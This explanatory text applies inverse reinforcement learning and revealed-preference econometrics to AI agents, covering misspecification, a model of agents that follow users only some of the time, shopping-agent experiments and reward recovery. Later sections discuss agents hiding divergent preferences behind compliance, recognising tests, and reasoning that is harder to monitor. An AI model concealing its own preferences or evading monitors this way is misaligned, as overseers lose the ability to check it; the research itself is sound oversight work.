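An agent may tend to choose what it prefers, but not exactly in the way the analyst thinks. Skalse and Abate write f for the rule that the analyst assumes maps rewards to policies, and g for the actual rule. The analyst observes the policy g(R*), where R* is the true reward, and looks for a reward R such that f(R) matches that policy. Skalse and Abate ask whether R has the same best policies as R*, or, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

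An analyst who assumes that the agent always takes a best action has no margin for error by either standard. Assuming the logit rule leaves some margin. In one version, the agent computes the value of each action with the ordinary Bellman equation and then applies the logit rule. An analyst who assumes this version will correctly identify the best policies if the agent takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that usually takes the best action and otherwise chooses at random.

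The stricter standard is much harder to meet. To be sure of ranking all policies correctly, the analyst has to assume the right rule in every respect except the noise scale σ. This is also true of the version with the soft Bellman equation.

The difference between the standards matters when the available options change. Suppose three items are worth 10, 9 and 0 to an agent that takes the best available item 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the others at random. It will take them 90, 5 and 5 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumes the logit rule will correctly infer that the first item is best, but will wrongly infer that the other two are equally good. If the first item sells out, the analyst will expect an even split between the other two, but the agent will take the second item 90 per cent of the time.

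Neither standard allows any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. In the two-state example, the agent moved from A 73 per cent of the time, and the reward for moving was about 6.6 when γ was 0.9. An analyst who assumed that γ was 0.95 would calculate a reward of 12.8 from the same choices.

An analyst's mistake about transition probabilities can make an agent appear to have a preference it doesn't have. Suppose an account costs $50 to open and saves $100 soon afterwards, but half of all applications fail after the agent has paid. If the agent knows this and cares only about money, it will be indifferent between applying and not applying. An analyst who thinks that every application succeeds will conclude that the agent dislikes opening an account as much as losing $50.

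Even a tiny mistake about the discount factor γ can cause a large error in the inferred preferences if the stakes are high enough. Suppose γ is 0.9, so the agent is indifferent to borrowing 90 now and repaying 100 at the next step. An analyst who thinks γ is 0.89 would calculate that the loan is worth 1 to the agent, and would infer from the indifference that the agent dislikes borrowing by the same amount. If the loan were a thousand times larger, the inferred dislike would be 1,000.

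Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They measure error on a scale from 0, when the inferred and true rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they are opposites. If either the assumed discount factor or the assumed transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the analyst can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

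These are worst cases. If the analyst knows that no loan is larger than 90, the apparent dislike in the example can't exceed 1. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which a wrong behavioural model could cause large errors but a more accurate one reduced them.

A similar result holds for small errors in the observed policy. Under the logit rule, and any other rule in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small error in the policy can reverse the inferred reward. For example, an agent that chooses one of two options 50.1 per cent of the time slightly prefers it, but an analyst who estimates the figure as 49.9 per cent will infer the opposite preference. However, the proof relies on rewards very close to zero, so an analyst who has reason to think that the agent's preferences are stronger can rule such cases out.

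### Good predictions from the wrong preferences

A wrong rule for linking preferences to choices can make someone who cares a lot about a task look indifferent to it. Suppose a person has nine days to write a report. Writing it takes one day's work, which they value at −1, and brings a later reward of 10 that falls by 0.1 for each day of delay. The person gives future work and rewards half the weight of present ones, a present bias that economists write as β = 0.5. Writing the report today is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4 to them, while writing it tomorrow seems to be worth 0.5 × (9.9 − 1) = 4.45. They therefore put it off every day until the last, when they write it.

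Without present bias, this person would have started on the first day. An analyst who assumes no present bias will therefore take eight days of waiting as strong evidence that the person values the report less than a day's work. More observations of the same kind will only make the analyst more confident in that conclusion. An analyst who allows for present bias can explain the delay without assuming that the person doesn't care about the report.

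A model can predict behaviour well even if it is based on the wrong preferences. For example, a student might study every evening for 99 days and sit an exam on day 100. A model in which the student enjoys studying is right on 99 days out of 100. A second model is correctly based on the student wanting to pass the exam, but it wrongly predicts a day off each week, so it makes about 14 mistakes. The first model predicts this record better, but it would fail badly if the student were excused from the exam. An analyst can tell whether the student enjoys studying or wants to pass by looking at situations where the two preferences would lead to different choices, even if those situations are a tiny part of the record.

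The analyst also has to know which options the agent considered. If the purchasing agent's search tool shows only five results, the agent may buy a harmful item because no safe one appeared. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues, who found that wrong assumptions about the available options can have catastrophic effects on the inferred reward.

### Mixtures of preferences

So far we have mostly assumed that a single set of preferences produced all the choices in a record. But some customers of a coffee shop mind the price more than others. Economists allow for this with the mixed logit model, in which each customer follows the logit rule but the weights in the utility function vary between customers. The share of customers who buy a product is then the average of their logit probabilities of buying it.

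Suppose half of the shop's customers have a price coefficient α of 0.5 and a utility δ of 1 for a free bag, and the other half have α = 3 and δ = 6. Both groups buy half of the time at $2. At $3 the first group buys 38 per cent of the time and the second 5 per cent, so the shop sells to 21 per cent of its customers overall. Identical customers with an α of about 1.3 would match these sales at both prices. But at $5 the shop would sell to 9 per cent of the mixed customers, nearly all of them from the first group, and to only 2 per cent of the identical customers.

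Choices at the third price show that the customers differ, though many other mixtures would fit the same three figures. *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) cites a proof by Fox and colleagues (2012) that choices identify the whole distribution of tastes in a mixed logit model if product characteristics vary richly enough.

### An agent that sometimes follows its user

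Suleymanov applies this idea to a single AI agent that chooses on behalf of a user. With probability κ, the compliance, the agent follows the user's preferences, and otherwise it follows its own. Its probability of choosing x from a menu S, the set of options on offer, is

P(x|S) = κ × u(x)/u(S) + (1 − κ) × v(x)/v(S)

where u(x) is the weight that the user's preferences give to x, v(x) is the weight that the agent's own preferences give to it, and u(S) and v(S) are the totals over the menu. These weights are the exponentials in the logit rule, so they are always positive and only their ratios matter.

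For options x, y and z, let u be (8, 1, 1), v be (1, 1, 8) and κ be 0.5. The user strongly prefers x, while the agent strongly prefers z.

| Menu | Following the user | Following itself | Observed choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | 89%, 11% | 50%, 50% | 69%, 31% |
| x, y, z | 80%, 10%, 10% | 10%, 10%, 80% | 45%, 10%, 45% |

The odds of x over y are 2.3 when only those two are available and 4.5 when z is added. Under the logit rule, the odds between two options never depend on what else is available, so no single logit agent could produce both odds. The odds change because the agent usually takes z when it follows its own preferences, so when z is available, 82 per cent of the choices of x or y come from following the user, who prefers x.

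An observer who saw only choices from the menu with all three options could not detect the mixture, because a single logit agent with weights of 4.5, 1 and 4.5 would produce the same choice probabilities. An observer who assumed a single agent would predict that it picks x over y 82 per cent of the time when z is missing, but the mixture's actual rate is 69 per cent.

Some changes to the menu don't help either. Adding or removing y leaves the odds of x over z at 1, because the two sets of preferences mirror each other. Suleymanov proves that the odds will change between at least one pair of menus if u and v differ, κ is strictly between 0 and 1, and there are at least three options.

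Inferring two sets of preferences from changing odds depends on the logit rule. A single agent might see y and z as close substitutes, as some customers see the house blend and the dark roast. Adding z would then reduce choices of y proportionally more than choices of x, raising the odds of x over y much as two sets of preferences would.

### Recovering κ with data on the user

If a tester also knows how the user would choose, the menus above are enough to find κ. The tester can ask the user to choose from the same menus, or invent a user whose preferences the agent is told to follow. Subtracting κ times the user's choice probabilities from the agent's leaves the part that reflects the agent's own preferences. This part has to obey the logit rule, so the odds of x over y must be the same with and without z. In the example, κ = 0.3 gives odds of 3 with z available and 1.6 without it, which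 violates the rule, while κ = 0.5 gives odds of 1 in both menus.

Suleymanov derives a formula that gives κ directly. Let P be the agent's choice probabilities and H the user's, and take two menus S and T that both contain x and y. Then

κ = [P(x|S)P(y|T) − P(y|S)P(x|T)] / [P(x|S)H(y|T) + H(x|S)P(y|T) − P(y|S)H(x|T) − H(y|S)P(x|T)]

The numerator is zero when the agent's odds are the same in both menus, so the tester needs two menus in which the odds differ. In the example, the formula gives 0.068/0.136 = 0.5. The remaining choices from the full menu are then 10, 10 and 80 per cent, which give the agent's own weights of 1, 1 and 8.

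The tester can check the model on other menus. If the model is right, every comparison in which the odds change must give the same κ, between 0 and 1. If one comparison gives 0.5 and another 0.8, the agent isn't mixing two logit rules in fixed proportions. The estimates could differ because the agent sees some options as close substitutes, or because it defers to the user more readily on some menus than on others.

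### Recovering κ from the agent's choices alone

Companies will usually have far more records of what an agent chose than of what its users would have chosen. Suleymanov shows that the agent's choices alone generally identify the two sets of preferences and how often the agent follows each, provided there are at least four options and the choices come from enough different menus.

The method starts with a guess k at the user's weight for y relative to x. For each menu M that contains both, the analyst calculates

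g(M) = k × P(x|M) − P(y|M)

If k is right, the choices that follow the user cancel out. What remains is inversely proportional to v(M), the total of the agent's own weights over the menu. The totals for {x, y, z, t} and {x, y} add up to the same sum as those for {x, y, z} and {x, y, t}, because each sum counts x and y twice and z and t once. A correct guess therefore satisfies

1/g(x,y,z,t) + 1/g(x,y) = 1/g(x,y,z) + 1/g(x,y,t)

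The agent's own weight for y relative to x also satisfies this equation, by symmetry. The equation can have a third solution, which is spurious.

In one of Suleymanov's examples, the user's weights for x, y, z and t are 1, 2, 4 and 5, the agent's are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and κ is 0.75. The equation for y has the solutions 2, 0.8 and 1.34, one of which is spurious. To find it, the analyst calculates the values of κ that each pair of solutions implies. The pair 2 and 0.8 implies 0.75 or 0.25, and the pair 2 and 1.34 implies 0.41 or 0.59. The third pair would require a negative probability. Repeating this for z gives 0.75 or 0.25 again, and also 0.06 or 0.94. Only 0.75 and 0.25 appear both times, so the correct solutions for y are 2 and 0.8.

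The analyst then has to match the weights across options, since the weight 2 could belong with either of the weights found for z. Only one match gives the same κ for both options. This step fails when κ is exactly 0.5, because both matches then give 0.5. The method therefore doesn't cover the earlier example, which has three options and a κ of 0.5.

Even when the method works, the analyst can't tell from the agent's choices which preferences belong to the user, because swapping u with v and κ with 1 − κ leaves every choice probability unchanged. The analyst knows how far the two sets of preferences differ but not, in the example, whether the agent follows its user's preferences or its own three quarters of the time.

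A little information about the user would settle this. If the user is known to prefer t to x, the weights of 1, 2, 4 and 5 must be the user's. Records of the same agent working for several users could also help, because if the agent's own preferences stay the same, the set of weights that changes between users belongs to the users.

### Aligned or compliant

If an agent always chooses exactly as the user would, we can't tell, even with data on the user, whether the agent is aligned, meaning that its preferences v match the user's preferences u, or has quite different preferences and always defers. Compliance κ has no effect on behaviour when u and v are the same, and v has no effect when κ is 1. Suleymanov points out that the two agents carry very different risks, because even a small fall in compliance could greatly harm the user if the agent's preferences differ.

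Suppose the company would choose a harmful item that is two dollars cheaper only 2 per cent of the time, while an agent that ignores harm would choose it 88 per cent of the time if it followed its own preferences. If that agent always follows the company instead (κ = 1), it buys the item 2 per cent of the time. If κ falls to 0.9, the rate rises to about 10 per cent. An aligned agent would buy it 2 per cent of the time at any value of κ.

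The company can't infer κ from its existing records, however much the menus varied. If the company and the agent respond to price in the same way, they have the same preferences over safe items. The odds of choosing one safe item over another are then the same for every value of κ, so an agent with a κ of 0.2 passes the test as easily as one with a κ of 1.

A tester could distinguish the aligned agent from the compliant one by changing the user. Suppose the tester poses as a second company, which doesn't mind harm and would buy the cheaper item 88 per cent of the time. A fully compliant agent would do the same, but an agent that shares the first company's preferences and has a κ of 0.5 would buy it only 45 per cent of the time.

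This comparison assumes that κ and v are the same for both companies. Developers who train an agent to refuse harmful requests break that assumption, because they want it to defer to the first company but not the second. The tester could then mistake the refusals for evidence that the agent cares about harm, when it may only have learned which users to obey.

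## Estimates of AI systems' preferences and how to check them

An analyst can rerun the same decision by an AI agent thousands of times, changing one price at random each time, which a shop can't do with a customer. Random prices are unrelated to anything else that affects the agent's choices, so the analyst doesn't need an instrument. But the results still describe only how the agent responds to what the analyst varied.

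### A mock shop with randomised listings

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and let AI models buy from it. Each page showed eight competing products, such as staplers or toothpastes, in two rows of four. The model received a picture of the page and instructions to choose a product that would suit a typical person. The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight product categories. On every page, they randomly shuffled the products' positions, assigned labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", and changed each product's price, rating and number of reviews.

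They then fitted a logit model to the choices of each of three AI models. It includes a constant for each product, and price enters as a logarithm, so the price coefficient measures the response to a percentage change. These are some of the estimates:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of price | −1.62 | −1.61 | −2.19 |
| Rating, per star | 4.91 | 8.30 | 5.39 |
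| Top row, compared with bottom row | 1.22 | 1.05 | 0.34 |
| First column, compared with fourth | −0.30 | 1.12 | −0.26 |
| Second column, compared with fourth | 0.56 | 0.02 | −0.74 |
| Third column, compared with fourth | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| "Overall Pick" label | 1.06 | 0.80 | 1.90 |

If all eight products were identical, the position coefficients alone would determine how often a model chose each one. For Claude Sonnet 4, the bottom right position has a utility of 0, and the second position in the top row has a utility of 1.22 + 0.56 = 1.78. The exponentials of these utilities are 1 and 5.9, and the exponentials for all eight positions add up to about 22. Dividing by this total shows that the model would choose the bottom right product 4.5 per cent of the time and the second product in the top row 27 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 would choose the top left product 37 per cent of the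 time.

The price and rating coefficients work the same way. If Claude Sonnet 4 chooses a product 10 per cent of the time, raising the product's price by 10 per cent reduces that to 8.7 per cent, and raising its rating by 0.1 of a star increases it to 15.4 per cent.

Gemini 2.5 Flash has a larger rating coefficient than Claude Sonnet 4, but this may only mean that its choices are less erratic. Comparing how each model trades ratings against price is safer. An extra 0.1 of a star offsets a 35 per cent price rise for Claude Sonnet 4 and a 28 per cent rise for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Gemini gives ratings less weight relative to price.

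By the same calculation, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offsets a price rise of 113 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Allouah and colleagues kept their changes small so as not to transform the market, and about 95 per cent of the prices they generated were between 56 and 180 per cent of the original. Fewer than one product in a hundred had its price raised by as much as 113 per cent, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed formula.

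The constant for each product includes the effect of everything about it that the experiment didn't vary, such as its brand and description. These features can strongly affect choices. In a separate experiment, the researchers had another AI model rewrite the title of one product in each category. That product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying, and a mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1.

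### How far the estimates carry over

We can check the logit model against another of their experiments. The researchers showed each AI model eight listings, identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. From the coefficients above, we would expect Claude Sonnet 4 to choose the higher-rated listing about 18 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 about 23 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 19 per cent. In fact they chose it 71, 85 and 100 per cent of the time.

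The models seem to respond much more strongly to a small difference when nothing else distinguishes the products. A logit model with fixed weights and a fixed σ can't represent this, because it gives a tenth of a star the same effect on the odds between two products whether or not they differ in other ways. The problem isn't extrapolation to unusual ratings, since the change in rating was well within the range of the main experiment.

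The estimates can also go out of date. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the top-row coefficient went from −0.07, a slight preference for the bottom row, to 0.59, which means the odds of choosing a product were 80 per cent higher in the top row than in the bottom row. The official release also changed without being renamed, and its top-row coefficient rose from 0.34 in August 2025 to 0.66 in September. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change over those weeks.

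Changing the prompt had larger effects. Allouah and colleagues told the models to ignore position and added that "the user is price sensitive". The price coefficient went from −1.7 to −5.6 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from −1.6 to −9.2 for GPT-4.1, and the "Overall Pick" label lost nearly all its influence on both models. But telling the models only to ignore position hardly reduced either model's position effects.

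The price coefficient therefore describes how a model shops for a particular kind of user. With the original prompt, it might reflect the model's own tastes or its guess about a typical person's tastes. Telling the two apart would require data on the user or a wider range of menus, as in Suleymanov's model of compliance.

### Price effects when ratings are equal

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, found a similar dependence on what else differs between products. They ran over 80,000 trials in which 17 models each chose between two products in an online shop. Their software altered the pages before the models saw them. The table gives the increase in the probability of choosing a product, in percentage points, when it is the cheaper of the two:

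| Model | Ratings and prices differ | Ratings equal | Ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 93 | −5 |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 76 | −9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 75 | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 20 | −10 |

In the last column, "cheaper" refers to the product that had the lower price before the researchers made the two prices equal. Once the prices were equal, none of the 17 models still showed a significant preference for or against that product. This suggests that the models had been responding to the price itself rather than to something else that cheap products have in common. With market data, researchers would have needed an instrument to rule out that other explanation.

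For 15 of the 17 models, price had a larger effect when the ratings were equal. Cherep and colleagues conclude that the models use a hierarchy of rules, in which price matters most when ratings don't settle the choice. An agent might, for example, always pick the higher-rated product and look at the price only if the ratings are equal. An analyst could report a price effect of 0 points for this agent if the ratings always differed and were unrelated to prices, but 100 points if the ratings were always equal, because being cheaper would then decide every choice.

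The researchers selected new pairs of products to match the ratings, and they allowed the two products to be further apart in a list sorted by price. Larger price gaps may therefore explain part of the increase between the first two columns.

Thirty people also made the original choices. A lower price raised their probability of choosing a product by 9 percentage points and a higher rating raised it by 5, but neither effect was statistically significant. For one model, o4 Mini, a higher rating raised the probability by 81 points.

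When the prompt described the user's preferences, the models followed them and ignored almost everything else. For a user "on a tight budget", they mostly stopped responding to ratings. An analyst who expected such a statement to change the weight on each attribute only slightly would predict the models' choices poorly.

### Willingness to pay for a hotel room

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, divided weights by price coefficients to estimate what Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro would pay for features of a hotel room. Each model made 240 choices between two hotel rooms on behalf of a user. The rooms came from an earlier study of human guests at a hotel in Hong Kong, which provides a comparison. These are some of the estimates, in Hong Kong dollars per night:

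| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

Room prices ranged from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200, so no choice had a price difference above HK$1,600. Llama's values for the club and for free cancellation are both higher than that, so they rely on the logit formula outside the range of the data.

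The problem was more serious when the prompt described a business traveller whose company would pay for everything. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimated value for club access rose to HK$92,562 a night. This amount means little because the model's choices in this setting hardly depended on price, so the calculation divided by a price coefficient close to zero.

When the prompt described a student on a tight budget, Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose the cheapest room, so the researchers couldn't estimate a logit model. The choices still give an upper bound on the value the model placed on a room's extras. Prices came in steps of HK$400, so when a room with better extras cost HK$400 more and the model turned it down, those extras were worth less than HK$400 to the model.

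The room descriptions also affected the estimates. Removing the prompt's statement that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails roughly halved the value of club access for all three models. Adding a passage about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets nearly doubled the value of the view for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than quadrupled it for the other two. These changes gave the models different information about what they were buying, so a sensible person might have responded to them too.

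The order of the rooms provides no such information, yet swapping the rooms changed Llama's value for the view from HK$511 to HK$193 and GPT-4o's from HK$116 to HK$365. Gemini 3.1 Pro's value changed only from HK$264 to HK$241, and the model was also the least sensitive to paraphrasing. Reusens and colleagues left several smaller models out of their results because these mostly chose the first room or appeared to prefer higher prices. Llama 3.2 3B chose the first room every time. An analyst could fit weights to such a model's answers, but the weights wouldn't describe what the model values in a room.

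### Utilities for outcomes and for polite speech

*Utility Engineering* (2025) applies the method to preferences about the world in general. It asks language models which of two outcomes they prefer and fits a utility to each outcome. It then uses the results to examine the models' political values, the weight they give to future rewards, and the rates at which they trade one good for another. It concludes that the models have coherent value systems that do more than repeat biases in their training data.

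Coherence of this kind restricts the answers. With 100 outcomes, there are 4,950 pairs but only 99 differences in utility to estimate, once the analyst has fixed the level and the scale. A model that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would not fit any set of utilities.

But answers can be coherent under one wording and give different utilities under another, which is a common objection to research that asks language models about their values. Reusens and colleagues studied hotel rooms, not these utilities, but the sensitivity they found is a reason to repeat the exercise with paraphrased questions and with the options in reverse order. Utilities that changed little across these versions would be better evidence of lasting preferences, although the analyst would still have to check whether they predict how the model acts.

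Another approach is to decide in advance which considerations could matter. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a psychological model of polite speech. In one of their scenarios, someone has baked a cake and asks for an opinion, and the language model chooses among eight replies, such as "not amazing". The utility of a reply is

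ω₁ × information + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × impression

where the last term measures how well the reply conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to be seen to strike. The probability of each reply follows the logit rule.

Prompting the models to be informative or kind shifted the weights in the expected direction, and by more than similar instructions shifted people's weights. On answers left out of the fitting, the mean squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen parameters. The estimates therefore have some predictive value, but beating random parameters is a low standard. Quite different weights, or a model that includes other considerations, might predict the answers equally well.

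### Recovering a known reward

Economists can't check an estimate of a consumer's tastes against the truth, but AI developers can come closer to such a check. They can train a model on a known reward, give an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) program only the model's behaviour, and compare the reward the program infers with the original.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, did this with toxic language. They used a classifier that scores how toxic a text is, and rewarded two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, for writing less toxic text. The IRL program then looked for a reward of the form

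R(o) = w·h(o) + b

where h(o) is a list of numbers with which the language model represents the text o. The program chose the weights w so that text from the trained model scored higher than text from the same model before training.

In a small trial with sentences such as "The neighbour is horrible", the recovered reward separated toxic from harmless sentences fairly well, with a precision of 75 per cent and a recall of 90 per cent. It ranked the sentences much less well. Its rank correlation with the true reward was 0.40, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

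In the main experiment, the recovered rewards classified texts as toxic or harmless with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger, slightly better than the true reward. An exact copy of the true reward would have scored the same as the original, so the higher accuracy means that the program found a somewhat different reward, which happened to agree better with the labels. This test therefore mainly measures how well the recovered rewards predict toxicity.

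The choice of examples also made the task easier. The program compared harmless text from the trained model with toxic text from the untrained one, so the researchers had already sorted the examples by the quantity they hoped to recover. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which quantity to sort by.

*Learning from Failures* measures recovery more directly. It also trains small models to avoid toxic language, then collects 20,000 pairs of texts, each with one text from before training and one from after. Its "failure-aware" method gives extra weight to pairs that the recovered reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. The paper measures the distance between the recovered and true scores after removing differences in level and scale. A distance of 0 means the two agree perfectly, and 2 means they are opposites. Unrelated scores with bell-shaped distributions would be about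 1.4 apart.

| Method | Classification (F1, higher is better) | Distance from true reward (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum-entropy IRL | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, using its own scores to find failures | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Failure-aware, using true labels to find failures | 0.757 | 0.628 |

The method that classified best inferred a reward further from the true one than standard IRL did. *Learning from Failures* reports in its text that this method had the smallest distance, but the paper's table contradicts this. The version that came closest used the true labels, which an auditor would not have.

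The paper proves that its method narrows the set of rewards that fit, and presents this as a reduction in non-identifiability. The proof relies on the analyst requiring a larger gap in reward between the two texts in a difficult pair, a requirement that doesn't come from the data. If the true reward gives the two texts nearly equal scores, this requirement can exclude it, so the smaller set isn't necessarily better.

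Here too, the accuracy of the recovered rewards depended on how much toxicity varied. The rewards moved closer to the truth as the researchers increased the share of pairs in which the first text was toxic and the second was not. When such pairs were rare, every method did worse, and the failure-aware method sometimes did worse than the standard ones.

They also used the recovered rewards to train new models. About 6 per cent of outputs were toxic when models were trained with the failure-aware reward, compared with 9 per cent with the standard IRL reward and 4 per cent with the true reward. This shows that the failure-aware reward is useful for reducing toxicity, but not that it would be correct about anything else.

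An auditor who has the model from before training can sometimes do without an IRL program. In *Learning from Failures*, training penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Let π₀ be the original probability of a text o in reply to a prompt p, π the new one, and λ the weight of the penalty. A model that maximises its expected reward minus the penalty has

π(o|p) = π₀(o|p) × exp(R(o)/λ) / Z(p)

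where Z(p) makes the probabilities add up to one. For two replies to the same prompt, Z(p) cancels, which gives

R(o₁) − R(o₂) = λ log[π(o₁|p)/π₀(o₁|p)] − λ log[π(o₂|p)/π₀(o₂|p)]

If training raises the probability of a polite reply from 20 to 60 per cent and cuts that of a rude one from 20 to 3 per cent, the polite reply earns about 3λ more reward than the rude one. This method works only if training has reached its optimum. It can't be used to compare the rewards of replies to different prompts, because Z(p) differs between prompts and the auditor doesn't know it.

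All these tests compare the recovered reward with the one the developer used in training. But the model may have learned a different goal, as the CoinRun agent did, in which case an IRL program that correctly identified that goal would appear to fail. Observing the model in new situations where the recovered reward and the training reward imply different choices could show whether the program or the training was at fault.

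A developer could also test whether an IRL method reports when the data can't determine a weight. Suppose the developer trains copies of the purchasing agent with weights on harm of 0, 3 and 6, offers them harmful items to check that each has learned its weight, and gives the analyst only records of safe purchases. A sound method should report that the weight on harm could be anything from zero upwards for every copy. A method that returned a single figure would fail, even if that figure were right for one of the copies.

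### Data other than choices

Economists sometimes supplement purchase data with surveys. They may ask buyers what they would have bought if their first choice had been unavailable. If most buyers of the house blend name the dark roast, the shop learns that the two are close substitutes without taking either off the shelf. Economists also ask people what they expect to happen to prices or to their own incomes, so that a dynamic model doesn't have to assume these expectations.

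A tester can find an AI agent's second choice by removing its first choice and having it choose again. Learning what the agent expects is harder, because its statements, like those of Claude Mythos 5 about its surroundings, may not match what governs its actions.

Researchers can also look inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool called the J++ lens, which converts the activations in the middle layers into the concepts they represent. In their tests, it was more reliable than its predecessor at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its internal activity into ordinary text.

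Such tools could help answer some questions that can't be settled from choices alone. If the purchasing agent pays to open a wholesale account, its activations might show whether it expects cheaper supplies, which would help separate present reward from expected future reward. They might also show whether the agent has recognised that it is being tested.

Finding a concept in an agent's activations doesn't show how much weight the agent gives it, though. The concept of harm might appear both in an agent that would pay six dollars to avoid a harmful item and in one that would buy the item anyway. To express the weight in dollars, the tester would still need choices in which avoiding harm costs money, or another way to link the activations to such choices.

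*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has found it difficult to explain completely how a model works, and now concentrates on research that could improve safety within about 18 months. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. But the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

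Estimates of AI systems' preferences are increasingly needed because models' written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Internal measurements can be tested on agents with known preferences. The developer who trained copies of the purchasing agent with different weights on harm could measure their activations while they buy safe items. If the measurements distinguished these copies, and also new copies not used to design the test, they would provide information about those weights that the purchase records lack. The developer would then have to show that the same measurements work on an agent with a different training history.
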